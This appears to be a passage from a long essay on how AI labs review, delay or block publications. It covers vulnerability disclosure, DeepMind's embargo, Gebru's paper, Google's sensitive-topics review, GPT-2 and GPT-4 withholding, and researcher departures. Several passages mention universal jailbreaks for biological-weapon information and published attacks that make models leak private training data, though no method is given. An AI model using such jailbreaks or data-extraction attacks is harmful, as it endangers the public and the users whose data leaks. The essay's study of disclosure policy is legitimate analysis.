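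The reporter still has to know which models are affected. FLARE-AI adds recipients based on the models listed in a report, so a researcher who has tested only one product could easily leave out other affected models. Longpre and colleagues' sample report, which covers the 2024 attack on OpenAI's models, lists only GPT-3.5 Turbo as the affected system, though Google's PaLM-2 shared the weakness.

Labs could fill this gap by warning one another. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* calls for a process for developers to tell each other about significant risks and how to reduce them. But Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when those competitors' models probably have the same flaw. A lab that did so would help its rivals to its own disadvantage, much as it does when it publishes research.

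Sending a report to more organisations also makes it more likely to leak before anyone has a fix. FLARE-AI lets the reporter decide how many organisations to send it to. It is too early to tell whether the form increases the number of reports or speeds up fixes, and Longpre and colleagues list both as questions for future research. The form also can't make a developer act on a report.

### The argument over confidentiality

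The labs argue that publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. OpenAI asks people who report security flaws to keep them private while it works on a fix, because this can protect users. Anthropic also mentions possible harm to customers and other parties. The argument is strongest for universal jailbreaks in biology. Anyone can copy a working prompt, which may stay effective for months and might also work on rival models. The people it endangers gain little from knowing about it, since they cannot protect themselves.

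Researchers reply that keeping a flaw secret does not remove it. "This vulnerability exists whether or not we report on it," Carlini and colleagues wrote, and another group had found the same weakness independently. In the 2023 case, too, others noticed the behaviour within about a month. Both attacks were fairly simple, however, and a complicated jailbreak might stay secret for longer. Nasr and colleagues also argued that people who build products on these models need to know that the models can leak private data, which is a reason to disclose a flaw even if no one else would find it.

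Much of this disagreement is about how long to wait and how much to reveal. Staying silent until a flaw is fixed makes sense for ordinary software, but a model flaw may never be fixed, so a fixed deadline is fairer to the public. At the deadline, a researcher can report which model's safeguard failed and how often, without revealing the prompt that defeated it. The terms of OpenAI's April biology programme appear to rule this out, because they restrict disclosure of findings as well as prompts. Someone who got past the safeguards on all five questions could collect $25,000 but apparently could not tell the public that the safeguards had failed.

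## When does review become a competitive tool?

A lab can block a paper to protect its sales and tell the author that the problem is safety or quality. The author may never learn the real reason, and outsiders seldom learn that the paper exists. Four questions help to distinguish a delay that protects people from one that protects the company:

1. Does the delay end on a date or at a stated event?
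2. Has the company told whoever the finding affects?
3. Would the same rule hold back a result that flatters the company?
4. Does the person deciding gain from the decision?

### How the four tests work

Delays that protect people usually have a natural end, such as when a vendor releases a patch, researchers fix an error, or someone removes private data. If a company cannot name such an end, it may not intend to publish at all. But an end date does not prove good motives. DeepMind reportedly introduced its six-month embargo to keep its lead over rivals.

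The test of whether the company has told the affected party applies mainly to papers about flaws. Withholding such a paper protects users only if someone is fixing the flaw in the meantime, so the company should at least have told whoever can fix it. The test does not apply to a paper about a faster training method, because no one needs to be warned about that.

To check for flattery, imagine the same study with the opposite result. Suppose reviewers reject a comparison of two chatbots because it used only 200 prompts. If they would have accepted 200 prompts in a study that their own chatbot won, the sample size was not the real reason. Selection like this misleads readers even if every published study is honest. Suppose two models are equally good, and each comparison between them has a random error that follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If a company publishes only the comparisons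 its own model wins, the average lead in its papers is

σ√(2/π) ≈ 0.8σ

With a standard deviation of 2.5 points, an invented figure, readers would see an average lead of 2 points where there is none.

Almost everyone at a lab gains at least a little from its success, particularly if they own shares, so decision-makers differ mostly in how much they stand to gain. A security engineer has less to gain from hiding an unflattering result than the head of communications does. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a long survey of large AI models, suggested that a neutral "staged release board" could help decide who gets early access to an unreleased model. Auditors would then have less reason to fear losing access if they shared unflattering outputs. The proposal concerned access to models, but authors who need their employer's approval to publish are in a similar position.

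### The papers DeepMind reportedly blocked

Scientists told the Financial Times in 2025 that DeepMind had held back papers because they would have helped rivals, showed Google's Gemini models behind competitors, or exposed weaknesses in ChatGPT. According to Nolan's *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (2026), DeepMind's general reply was that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider research community.

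Papers that would help rivals are the easiest to judge, because DeepMind's leader has acknowledged the commercial motive. The rule holds back even a new technique that beats everyone else's and would make DeepMind look good, so the company is protecting a trade secret rather than its image. The public still loses the research for at least six months, or permanently if DeepMind refuses to publish the paper. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian start-up Iris.ai, told The Next Web that it was hard to imagine DeepMind releasing a project as important as AlphaFold so readily under the new rules. This may overstate the rules' reach, since the embargo reportedly covers generative AI and AlphaFold predicts protein shapes.

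Holding back comparisons that Gemini loses is much harder to defend. Labs routinely publish favourable benchmark scores when they launch a model, so a rule against unfavourable ones selects results by whether they flatter the lab. The delay would naturally end only when Gemini caught up, and by then the comparison would be out of date. DeepMind might have had good objections to particular papers, for example that Gemini was set up badly, but a reviewer with that objection can ask for a better experiment.

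The papers about ChatGPT are the most complicated case. According to ITdaily, DeepMind blocked some research on vulnerabilities in other companies' systems to avoid appearing "hostile". *DeepMind Tightens AI Research Publication Controls*, an online news digest, reports the reply that DeepMind still publishes security findings under a responsible disclosure policy. The digest doesn't say who gave this reply, so the reply deserves less weight than a company statement.

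Google's record partly supports the reply. DeepMind researchers published attacks on OpenAI's models in 2023 and 2024, after telling OpenAI and giving it time to respond. Google Cloud says its security team found and fixed flaws in Vertex AI, Google's platform for building AI applications. The team then found similar flaws at "another large cloud provider" and reported them through that company's normal channel. However, a lab can publish most of its security findings and still block a few. To answer the accusation, DeepMind would have to show that the disputed papers had been published or explain why they had not.

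### Why disclosure rules don't justify permanent silence

Responsible disclosure gives DeepMind a reason to delay a paper on ChatGPT's flaws, but only for a limited time. Suppose DeepMind tells OpenAI about a flaw on 1 April and allows 90 days for a fix. That period ends on 30 June, whether or not OpenAI has fixed the flaw. If DeepMind also applies a six-month embargo from 1 April, the paper appears on 1 October. Concern for ChatGPT's users explains the first three months of the delay, and DeepMind needs some other reason for the rest. If DeepMind blocks the paper altogether, responsible disclosure still explains only the first 90 days.

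The press accounts don't make clear whether DeepMind told OpenAI about the flaw privately or told nobody. If it told only OpenAI, OpenAI could fix the flaw and make ChatGPT's users safer. But other labs with the same weakness would not learn of it, and customers could not consider it when choosing a product. If DeepMind told nobody, the flaw would stay open to anyone else who found it.

AI labs have fair reasons to be nervous about publishing a competitor's flaws. Readers may dismiss the paper as marketing. If the finding is wrong, the lab has unfairly damaged a rival and may face a lawsuit. Testing a rival's product can also breach its terms of service, and a public quarrel could make labs less willing to warn one another about shared dangers. If Google published flaws in an OpenAI model, OpenAI might retaliate by publishing flaws in Gemini, although users would benefit from that if both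 companies followed disclosure rules.

Most of these worries can be addressed without blocking publication. For example, the 2024 paper on OpenAI's models is hard to call hostile, because one of its authors worked at OpenAI and it also exposed a weakness in Google's own PaLM-2.

A fixed rule also helps. Vendors know that Project Zero's deadline applies to all of them, so they can infer little about Google's attitude towards a particular vendor from publication on day 90. If managers at DeepMind decide case by case which flaws in ChatGPT to publish, each paper looks like a choice to embarrass OpenAI. This gives the managers a reason to refuse publication, one that Project Zero doesn't have.

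### Google and Timnit Gebru's paper

The paper that Google asked Timnit Gebru to withdraw in 2020 was "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots". MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) summarises a draft supplied by a co-author, the linguist Emily Bender. It set out four main risks of large language models:

- Training them uses a lot of energy, which favours rich organisations while climate change hits poor communities hardest.
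- Their training data is too large for anyone to check for racist, sexist or otherwise abusive text.
- They draw effort away from models that might achieve real understanding or need less data.
- Their fluent text can fool people, for instance in election misinformation.

Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces emails from both sides. Gebru wrote that she had told the public relations and policy staff about the paper before writing it, and that two months later they had given no feedback. Her manager's manager then called a meeting at a few hours' notice and told her that "it has been decided" that she must retract the paper by 27 November. She asked what was wrong with it and what she could change. Eventually her manager was allowed to read feedback to her from a confidential document, but she was not allowed to know who had contributed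 to it.

In the other email, Jeff Dean told staff that a team from several parts of the company had reviewed the paper, and that he and another manager had made the final decision. Gebru had asked for the names of everyone they consulted and the exact feedback, and said she would otherwise agree on a date to leave. Google treated this as a resignation, but Gebru says the company fired her.

Google's decision does badly on the question of when the delay would end. A journal that finds gaps in a paper usually asks for revisions. On Gebru's account, Google ordered a retraction and never named a revision that would satisfy it. Dean complained of having only a day's notice, but that would justify only holding the paper for the missing two weeks. Bender said she was "very open" to adding references to a list that already had 128, and the conference's referees had yet to judge the paper.

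Dean's strongest argument was that the paper contained a serious error. At a staff meeting in February 2021, he said it was a problem to cite data "off by close to a factor of a hundred" while ignoring better figures (Dastin and Dave, 2021, *Google pledges changes to research oversight after internal revolt*). In the remarks quoted there, he did not say which figure he meant. The draft cited an estimate that one method of designing and training a language model would emit 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, about as much as five American cars over their lifetimes. If Dean meant this estimate and was right, the true figure is closer to 3 tonnes, or a twentieth of one car's lifetime emissions. Gebru replied that many of Google's peer institutions had cited the same research. An error that large should be corrected before publication, but the correction would take only an afternoon.

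Dean also objected, in a statement quoted by Information Age, that the paper highlighted risks without pointing to ways of understanding and reducing them. Applied as a general rule, this objection would make criticism harder to publish than praise. An even-handed rule would also require anyone announcing a better language model to discuss its risks, and there is no sign that Google asked for that. The draft did mention some research on cutting energy use and measuring bias, though it argued that these efforts were not enough.

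As head of Google's research division, Dean was responsible for much of the work the paper criticised. One of the models it discussed, BERT, helped run Google's search engine. He was therefore well placed to spot a technical mistake and also had an interest in finding one. Reviewers inside a company often have both the expertise and the interest, which is a good reason to let outside referees settle scientific objections.

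The paper came out in early 2021 anyway. Margaret Mitchell, who led the ethics team with Gebru, was listed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell", without a Google affiliation, and said through a lawyer that the company had ordered her to remove her name. Fortune (2021) reported that in February the head of the research division acknowledged that the situation "should have been handled with more sensitivity". The apology covered Google's treatment of Gebru but not its decision about the paper. Google fired Mitchell the same day, saying that she had taken confidential documents and colleagues' private data from its network. Mitchell said she had acted to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and about Gebru's dismissal.

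### The "sensitive topics" review

Three weeks after Gebru's departure, Reuters' *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020) described a second layer of review at Google. Researchers had to consult the legal, policy and public relations teams before starting work on dozens of subjects, including face analysis, China, the oil industry, COVID-19, self-driving cars and bias in Google's own services. Three employees said the policy had begun in June. Reuters could not establish whether Gebru's paper went through this review.

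Reuters had seen internal web pages and correspondence as well as talking to staff, so this evidence is better than most about internal review. It found three papers that changed after company reviewers intervened:

| Subject | Draft | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| Systems that recommend content | Warned of disinformation, unfair results and political polarisation; mentioned YouTube | Says they can promote accurate information, fairness and diversity; names no Google product |
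| Machine translation | Referred to mistakes by Google Translate | Says the authors used Google Translate, and mentions separately that they fixed inaccurate translations |
| Models that repeat their training data | Described possible breaches of copyright and European privacy law | Leaves out the legal risks |

In the first case, a senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", adding that this did not mean hiding from real challenges. The published paper also left out the credit to Google's researchers, and Reuters could not determine why.

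Authors and reviewers exchanged more than 100 emails about the third paper, on memorised training data. The paper showed that a model could reproduce a page of a Harry Potter novel. Nicholas Carlini, one of the authors, later wrote to hundreds of colleagues about "deeply insidious" edits by Google's lawyers. Dastin and Dave report from the email that the lawyers had required the authors to change "concerns" to "considerations" and "dangers" to "risks". The lawyers also had them delete the finding that the model leaked copyrighted text, along with references to Google's technology.

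Google disputed that its lawyers had tried to control the paper's tone. It said it had no objection to the subject, and that the lawyers edited the paper thoroughly because it used some legal terms inaccurately. This could explain removing the word "breach", which has a legal meaning, but not replacing "dangers" with "risks" or deleting a result. A company that trains models on copyrighted text has an interest in keeping such a result out of its researchers' papers.

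As written, the policy was neutral, because it applied to subjects regardless of the findings. All three known interventions made the papers more favorable to Google or its technology, which suggests that reviewers did not apply it neutrally. However, three papers are a small sample, and an unrepresentative one, because Reuters learned of them from unhappy researchers, and few people complain to a reporter when a lawyer makes them tone down a favorable claim. Dean also said that Google's researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the previous year, so most such work was getting through review in some form.

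Google conceded part of the criticism. Dean told the February meeting that the sensitive topics review "is and was confusing", and he put Zoubin Ghahramani, a senior research director, in charge of clarifying it. Managers promised a questionnaire by mid-2021 to assess each project's risks, and said most papers would need no extra vetting. Ghahramani told staff they had to be comfortable with the discomfort of self-critical research. These changes made the procedure easier to follow, but the reported remarks do not include any limit on what lawyers could ask authors to remove.

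### OpenAI's economists

WIRED's mostly anonymous sources said OpenAI was reluctant to publish some economic findings, including evidence that AI would displace workers. Economics researcher Tom Cunningham's departure in September 2025 was the best known, and at least one other member of the team had also left. According to eWeek, people who had seen Cunningham's farewell message told WIRED that he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". Landymore's headline, *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth*, goes further than Cunningham's reported words, which do not accuse OpenAI of suppressing a particular result.

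Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded in an internal message that WIRED saw. He wrote that OpenAI should talk about hard subjects, but that because it is also the company putting AI into the world, "we are expected to take agency for the outcomes". This could mean that OpenAI should help solve the problems it describes. That is a reasonable ambition, but as a condition for publishing it would work like Dean's objection to Gebru's paper, because it would delay only bad news until there was a remedy. OpenAI has no remedy for unemployment, so bad news about it could be delayed for a very long time. Kwon may also have been commenting generally on the company's role, without intending a new condition.

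OpenAI denied suppressing research. A spokesperson told WIRED that the company had expanded its economic work since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, in 2024. That expansion could be real and everything the unnamed staff said could still be true, because a team can publish more papers and still leave out the pessimistic ones.

The most useful test is whether a lab publishes flattering findings more readily than unflattering ones. WIRED's sources contrasted OpenAI's reported reluctance to publish research on job losses with a prominent report that its products save workers 40 to 60 minutes a day. The time savings and the job losses may even come from the same effect. If AI saves 48 minutes a day for each of ten people working eight-hour days, it saves eight hours in total, and the employer can either do more work with ten people or the same work with nine. A research team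 free to follow its evidence would want to know which happens.

An outsider cannot conclude from one report that OpenAI blocked findings about jobs. No published account names a finished paper that the company refused to release, and economists may have had better data on time savings than on jobs, which take longer to change. The case would be much stronger if a former employee produced a rejected draft and the reasons for rejecting it.

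The reporting lines are another cause for concern. The economists were part of Miles Brundage's AGI Readiness team until October 2024, when he left and the team broke up. Brundage said that they would move to Chatterji, Fortune (2024) reported. Chatterji reports to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. Lehane made his name in damage control for the Clinton White House. If he or his staff decide which findings to publish, they do so while also responsible for protecting OpenAI's reputation with governments. WIRED's account, as relayed, identifies the team's managers but doesn't establish who approves its papers.

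According to Fortune, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had earlier rebuked Helen Toner, then a board member, for co-authoring an outside paper on AI safety that implicitly criticised the company. Employees who knew of the episode could have guessed which papers might cause trouble without a written rule.

In 2026 OpenAI invited outside researchers to apply to its Economic Research Exchange, a programme of collaborations on AI's economic effects. It said it would judge proposals partly on the rigour of their methods and their potential to produce credible external evidence. The programme could answer some of the criticism, provided the researchers may publish whatever they find. But OpenAI also considers how well proposals fit its priorities, so it can still influence which questions get studied.

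Anthropic's example suggests that AI companies can gain from alarming findings as well as optimistic ones. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has repeatedly warned that AI could automate a large share of office work. David Sacks, then advising the White House on AI, accused the company of using fear to win regulation that would suit it. Whether or not Sacks was right, a forecast of mass job losses also advertises how capable the product is. To judge whether a finding flatters a company, an outsider has to know what the company wants its customers and regulators to believe.

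### GPT-2 and the argument from danger

OpenAI's GPT-2 was the first prominent case of a lab holding back a language model because it might be dangerous. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced the model in February alongside a technical paper, but OpenAI withheld the full version, the training code and the dataset. The company feared that people would use the model to impersonate others or mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. It called the decision "an experiment in responsible disclosure", admitted that it might be wrong, and promised to discuss the policy publicly in six months.

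OpenAI then released larger versions in stages. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate how credible the text from three of them was:

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Not given |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The last step added only 0.19 points, which OpenAI gave as one reason to release the full model. It had also seen no strong evidence of misuse, although its partners at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda.

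The GPT-2 release does well on most of the tests. OpenAI set a date for reviewing its decision and kept to it. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how the company also gave outside researchers early access and consulted companies that disinformation campaigns might target. OpenAI had less to gain commercially than it would three years later, when it launched ChatGPT. But OpenAI alone made the decision, and announcing that a model may be too dangerous to release is good publicity. The announcement ended by inviting readers to apply for jobs. Solaiman and colleagues thought press attention to the announcement had prompted the talk of misuse they found on internet forums. This talk had declined by May.

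The delay probably achieved less as time went on. Two master's students at Brown University built and released a similar model, partly to show that others could do it. Another student, in Munich, made a copy but decided against publishing it after talking to researchers. By November Solaiman and colleagues accepted that secrecy was no longer a valid strategy, because motivated people could reproduce the results. Other groups had released larger language models since August. OpenAI still kept to its timetable to give the field one complete example of a staged release, so the final three months did more for that experiment than for public safety.

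Opinion at the time was divided. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* argued that AI research could progress sustainably only if developers considered how people might misuse their models. MIT Technology Review reported that Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, an industry-backed non-profit whose members included OpenAI, called the staged release "a useful experiment". Others said that the copies had made it pointless.

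### When a finding should stay private

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) makes the best general argument for withholding some research. It observes that both sides in the GPT-2 debate borrowed their ideas from computer security. Publishing a software flaw usually helps defenders because a patch is quick to write, easy to distribute and completely effective, and because attackers have a good chance of finding the flaw on their own. These conditions may not hold for AI research.

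A simplified version of their argument needs only two numbers. Let q be the chance that attackers get hold of a finding even if nobody publishes it, and s the share of the harm that defenders can prevent once they know about it. Let H be the harm if attackers use the finding and nobody has prepared. If the finding stays completely secret, the expected harm is qH. If someone publishes it, attackers certainly know, but defenders prevent a share s, which leaves (1 − s)H. Publishing is therefore safer than secrecy when

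q + s > 1

A third option is to tell only the defenders, which leaves an expected harm of q(1 − s)H. With H set at 100 and invented values for q and s, the results are:

| Finding | q | s | Secret | Published | Defenders only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software flaw | 0.5 | 0.9 | 50 | 10 | 5 |
| Way to make a virus deadlier | 0.1 | 0.2 | 10 | 80 | 8 |

Publishing is far better than secrecy for the software flaw but far worse for the virus research. Telling only the defenders is best in both rows, but this assumes that they work as hard in private as in public. If a vendor with no deadline prevents only half the harm from the software flaw, the figure for telling only the defenders rises from 5 to 25, and publishing becomes the better option. This is why a private report of a software flaw needs a deadline. The same change to the virus row would make little difference, because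 there is hardly any defence to speed up.

Some AI findings resemble the virus, such as a universal jailbreak that gets chatbots to explain how to make a biological weapon. Shevlane and Dafoe concluded that openness probably does less for security in AI than in software. They also rejected the common excuse that another group will soon publish the same thing. If every group reasons this way, the finding comes out even when they would all prefer it didn't, so Shevlane and Dafoe suggest asking what rule the whole field should follow.

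However, their framework counts only deliberate misuse. It leaves out the benefits of research to science, the economy and public oversight, so a paper could fail this calculation and still be worth publishing. A lab can also publish part of its work, for example by describing a result without releasing the code, or by releasing the code without the trained model. A lab that cites danger should be able to explain which part is dangerous and why it cannot publish the rest.

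### GPT-4 and mixed motives

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) cites "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models" as the reasons. It discloses little more than that GPT-4 is a transformer trained on public and licensed data and then refined with human feedback.

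Citing competition as well as safety as reasons to withhold details of GPT-4 was more candid than citing safety alone, but OpenAI had handled GPT-2 better. This time it set no date or condition for releasing the missing details. It promised to share more with third parties who could advise on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of openness, but it didn't name them or commit to following their advice. OpenAI was also now selling the product whose details it was withholding, although it was not simply hiding bad news, since the report covers GPT-4's limitations as well as its abilities.

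Safety and commercial reasons for withholding information are hard to separate because the same people would use the information. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that publication most helps those who are skilled enough to apply a finding but could not have discovered it themselves. An ordinary criminal could not use the recipe for GPT-4, which would take a great deal of money and computing power to follow. The most likely users were other well-funded labs. If OpenAI believed that those labs would be less careful, it had a safety reason as well as a commercial one not to help them. A lab that thinks it is the most responsible in the field may sincerely regard almost any help to competitors as dangerous.

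An outsider can learn about motives only from cases where danger and competition point in different directions:

| | Would help rivals | Would not help rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | Either motive leads to secrecy | Only a safety motive leads to secrecy |
| Harmless | Only a commercial motive leads to secrecy | Either motive leads to publication |

GPT-4's training method belongs in the top left cell if one accepts OpenAI's view of the danger. Withholding it is equally likely under either motive, so an outsider can't infer OpenAI's motive from that decision. A method that only makes chatbots cheaper to run is closer to the bottom left, and a lab that said it withheld such a method for safety reasons would deserve suspicion. But outsiders rarely see the papers that a lab withholds, and people disagree about which findings are dangerous.

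The timing of a lab's secrecy doesn't establish its motive either. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) recounts that OpenAI released its first language model openly, released GPT-2 in stages, and kept the weights of GPT-3 and later models private. Some observers noticed that the secrecy began when the models became economically useful. A commercial motive would explain that timing, but so would a safety motive, because a model that writes well enough to sell is also better at writing scams.

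A lab's behavior after the danger has passed reveals more about its motives. Models that anyone can download have long since overtaken GPT-4, so disclosing its size and training method could hardly help anyone do harm now. A company that withheld these details only for safety would no longer have a reason to, but one protecting its business might still want to keep rivals and copyright lawyers from seeing how it built its datasets.

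Internal documents can also reveal motives, though usually years later. Ilya Sutskever's 2016 email about sharing research to attract recruits became public because Elon Musk sued OpenAI. But a reviewer who worries about both misuse and market share may write down only the more respectable reason, and may not know which one decided the matter.

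## Do publication limits drive researchers away?

Publication limits have led some researchers to leave frontier labs, but they probably explain only a small part of recent departures. Nicholas Carlini and Miles Brundage both said publicly that the limits were one reason they left. Most people who change employers never publish their reasons, and many of those who left Google DeepMind could earn far more elsewhere.

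### A publishing ban as a pay cut

Researchers who change jobs can show their published papers to a new employer. Their code, internal reports and unpublished results stay with the old one, so the new employer has to judge that work by interviews and reputation. A job that allows publishing therefore gives researchers both a salary and papers they can show to future employers.

Suppose a researcher earns $300,000 a year at a lab that lets her publish, and would want at least $60,000 more to work at one that doesn't. Economists call the extra $60,000 her required wage premium. If her lab bans publishing and doesn't change her salary, the ban is about as bad for her as a $60,000 pay cut. An embargo is less bad for her than a ban, because her papers come out eventually.

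### Stern's study of job offers

This premium is hard to measure by comparing different researchers' salaries, because the best researchers tend to get both higher pay and more freedom. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), the economist Scott Stern avoided this problem by comparing the offers that different employers had made to the same person. He studied biologists finishing postdoctoral posts, who often receive several job offers before they accept one.

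An example with invented salaries shows why this matters:

| | Offer with publishing | Offer without publishing | Job taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher A | $90,000 | $100,000 | Without publishing |
| Researcher B | $135,000 | $150,000 | With publishing |

A and B would each earn 10 per cent less in the job that allows publishing. But B, whom employers value more highly, took that job, so comparing only the jobs they took would make it seem to pay $35,000 more.

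Stern found that employers who let scientists pursue and publish their own research offered them salaries roughly a fifth to a quarter lower. The result held when Stern left out offers from universities, but it depended on comparing offers made to the same person.

The discount may understate how much scientists care about publishing. Stern pointed out that a company whose staff publish may also hear of useful discoveries earlier, which makes the staff more productive and could raise their pay. But the employers in question also let people choose their own topics, so scientists may have accepted part of the discount in return for that freedom. The difference between the two freedoms matters for AI labs because several have tightened publication review and moved researchers on to products at about the same time.

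### Some scientists would give up publishing for nothing

Stern measured an average, and later surveys suggest that few scientists are close to it. Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, asked more than 1,900 science and engineering PhD candidates about jobs that allowed publishing and better-paid jobs that did not. Some candidates would have refused to give up publishing for almost any salary. But of those most likely to look for research jobs in industry, over a third would have given it up for no extra pay.

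Part of the explanation is that people who care most about publishing tend to avoid companies. *A taste for science* (Roach and Sauermann, 2010) found that PhD students who preferred industry cared more about salary and access to resources than those who preferred universities, and had a weaker "taste for science".

How much researchers mind publication limits also depends on why they want to publish. *The Price of Silence*, an earlier survey of 1,400 junior life scientists by Sauermann and Roach, found that people who saw papers mainly as a way to compete for jobs asked for a smaller pay premium to give up publishing than people who wanted to advance knowledge. Higher pay can make up for a lost paper if its purpose was to raise future earnings, but it is a poor substitute for someone who wants other scientists to use the result.

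Both surveys found that scientists with more ability or better training asked for a higher premium. Candidates in the 2014 survey rated their own ability, so the result could partly reflect confidence. If the finding is right, though, a company that stops publishing risks losing the people it most wants to keep.

An invented lab of 100 researchers shows what a wide spread of preferences does. Suppose that 35 of them don't care about publishing, 50 would accept a ban for 10 per cent more pay, and 15 would want 50 per cent more. The average premium is

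(35 × 0 + 50 × 10 + 15 × 50) / 100 = 12.5 per cent

If the lab bans publishing and raises everyone's pay by 12.5 per cent, it fully compensates its staff on average. But it still loses the 15 who care most about publishing if they can find equally good jobs that allow it.

These surveys are a limited guide to frontier labs. They asked people what they would do in hypothetical jobs, mostly outside AI and at ordinary salaries. They also covered people choosing a first job, who can avoid secretive employers from the start. A researcher who joined an open lab and then saw the rules change may mind the restrictions more. A former DeepMind engineer told Nolan that most people who joined before ChatGPT had come to work in a research lab, so DeepMind had probably attracted an unusual number of people who wanted to publish.

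### Nicholas Carlini leaves DeepMind

Carlini's account is the clearest first-hand evidence that publication review can lead a researcher to leave a lab. When he left DeepMind in March 2025, he described two beliefs about publishing that he said the lab's leaders did not share. He thought research on security and on flaws in machine learning should be "open by default", because the field still has a lot to learn and little time to learn it. He also thought scientific papers should be written for scientists, without the gloss of a press release or "the linguistic hedging of a legal brief".

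The belief about hedging recalls Carlini's complaint at Google four years earlier, when lawyers changed the wording of a paper on memorised training data. It also shows that a lab can lose a researcher over how it edits papers, even if it allows their publication. DeepMind had not stopped Carlini from publishing, but he pointed out that outsiders who saw his papers appear regularly could not tell that he had had to push for their release.

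He blamed DeepMind's leadership and praised his colleagues and immediate managers. He shared his detailed complaints only inside Google, so readers of his post cannot tell which papers had trouble getting approved or whether the reviewers had good reasons. Still, he was a successful researcher with no obvious motive to invent a grievance, and he said approval had become so difficult that he could no longer do his most important work effectively.

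Carlini also admitted that he was leaving an otherwise fantastic job over something he found "mildly annoying", and called it a privilege to be able to. Departures may therefore be a poor measure of discontent, because someone with several good offers can leave over a small frustration while a colleague whose visa or mortgage depends on the job puts up with a much larger one.

He could probably have published more freely at a new security non-profit, for which he had potential funders, or at a university, which he briefly considered. He chose Anthropic mainly because a company that trains large models would let him influence their design before release. He also thought he was better at technical work than at advising others, and he could leave Anthropic after two months without wasting a donor's money. So publishing mattered enough to make him leave DeepMind, but other things mattered more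 when he chose where to go next.

Anthropic had also given him special assurances about his research. He planned to stay for a year and then reconsider. He was apparently still there in spring 2026, when he appeared in Anthropic's video about Project Glasswing, which Willison, a software developer, quoted on his blog. The arrangement therefore seems to have worked tolerably well for him, but his case is little evidence of how a junior researcher without such assurances would fare.

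### Miles Brundage leaves OpenAI

Brundage thought some limits on publishing were reasonable, but when he left OpenAI in October 2024 he wrote that "for me the constraints have become too much". His complaint is persuasive partly because it is moderate.

He gave other reasons as well. He had no time at OpenAI for some of the research he thought important. He wanted to be less biased, and to seem less biased, when he wrote about regulating companies like his employer. He had already given executives and the board much of the advice he had to offer. He said the reasons were hard to rank but each had played some part.

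Looser review would have addressed only some of Brundage's concerns. Even if OpenAI had approved every paper he wrote, readers could still have discounted his views on AI regulation because OpenAI paid him. He concluded that some policy research is better done outside industry, and that this is probably less often true of technical work on safety and security. He still told readers that OpenAI was a good place for many people to work, and he hoped to publish a paper with the company after leaving.

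His plan to start or join a non-profit organisation, where no AI company would review his work, fits his explanation. Tom Cunningham, an economist who left OpenAI a year later, reportedly had a related complaint about the tension between research and advocacy. Policy and economics researchers may be especially likely to leave over publication limits, because their findings can embarrass an employer and most of them can work without access to a lab's unreleased models.

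### Yann LeCun leaves Meta

LeCun's departure from Meta is weaker evidence because he had many other problems with the company. In September 2025, he talked about quitting as chief scientist of FAIR, which he had co-founded in 2013. According to The Information, the changes that bothered him included the extra publication review and Meta's push to get more products out of the lab. The Decoder adds that he was reacting partly to Shengjia Zhao's appointment as chief scientist of Meta's superintelligence labs.

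Meta had reorganised its AI work around those labs that June. It invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its 28-year-old chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead the new division. LeCun, who had reported to Meta's chief product officer, now reported to Wang. In October Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI division. In *The rise of Yann LeCun*, Smith (2025) also recalls that former employees had described FAIR as "dying a slow death" earlier in the year, months before anyone reported the new review.

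LeCun told staff on 19 November that he would leave at the end of the year to start a company, according to Bloomberg's *Meta AI Pioneer LeCun Announces Exit, Plans New Startup* (2025). In a later interview with the Financial Times, relayed in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, he objected to taking direction from Wang, whom he called inexperienced in research. He also complained that Meta's new recruits were devoted to large language models, which he considers a dead end on the way to superintelligence, and said that staying had become "politically difficult".

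None of those remarks mentions publication review. The closest is his comment that many people at Meta, perhaps including Wang, would have liked him to stop telling the world that language models are a dead end. He said his integrity as a scientist would not let him comply. He was complaining about pressure on his public statements, which may bother a scientist as much as a delayed paper does but is different from an extra reviewer at FAIR.

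In January 2026 LeCun told MIT Technology Review that American AI companies were becoming less open as competition grew, which he considered a strategic mistake. He also criticised Meta's decision to close FAIR's robotics group, but said he bore no grudge and suggested that Meta might be the first customer of his new company, AMI Labs. AMI Labs plans to publish academic papers and release some of its technology openly, according to a TechCrunch report cited by SiliconANGLE (2026). LeCun clearly still values publishing, but his dispute with Meta over language models and his new manager would probably have made him leave even without the new review.

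### The Zeki figures on DeepMind's staff

Zeki Data, a British company that analyses the market for technical talent, has tried to measure the movement of staff between labs. It used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies, and excluded managers and executives. Nolan reported the results in August 2026, including the number of people who joined each lab for every one who left:

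| Company | Period | Arrivals per departure |
|---|---|---|
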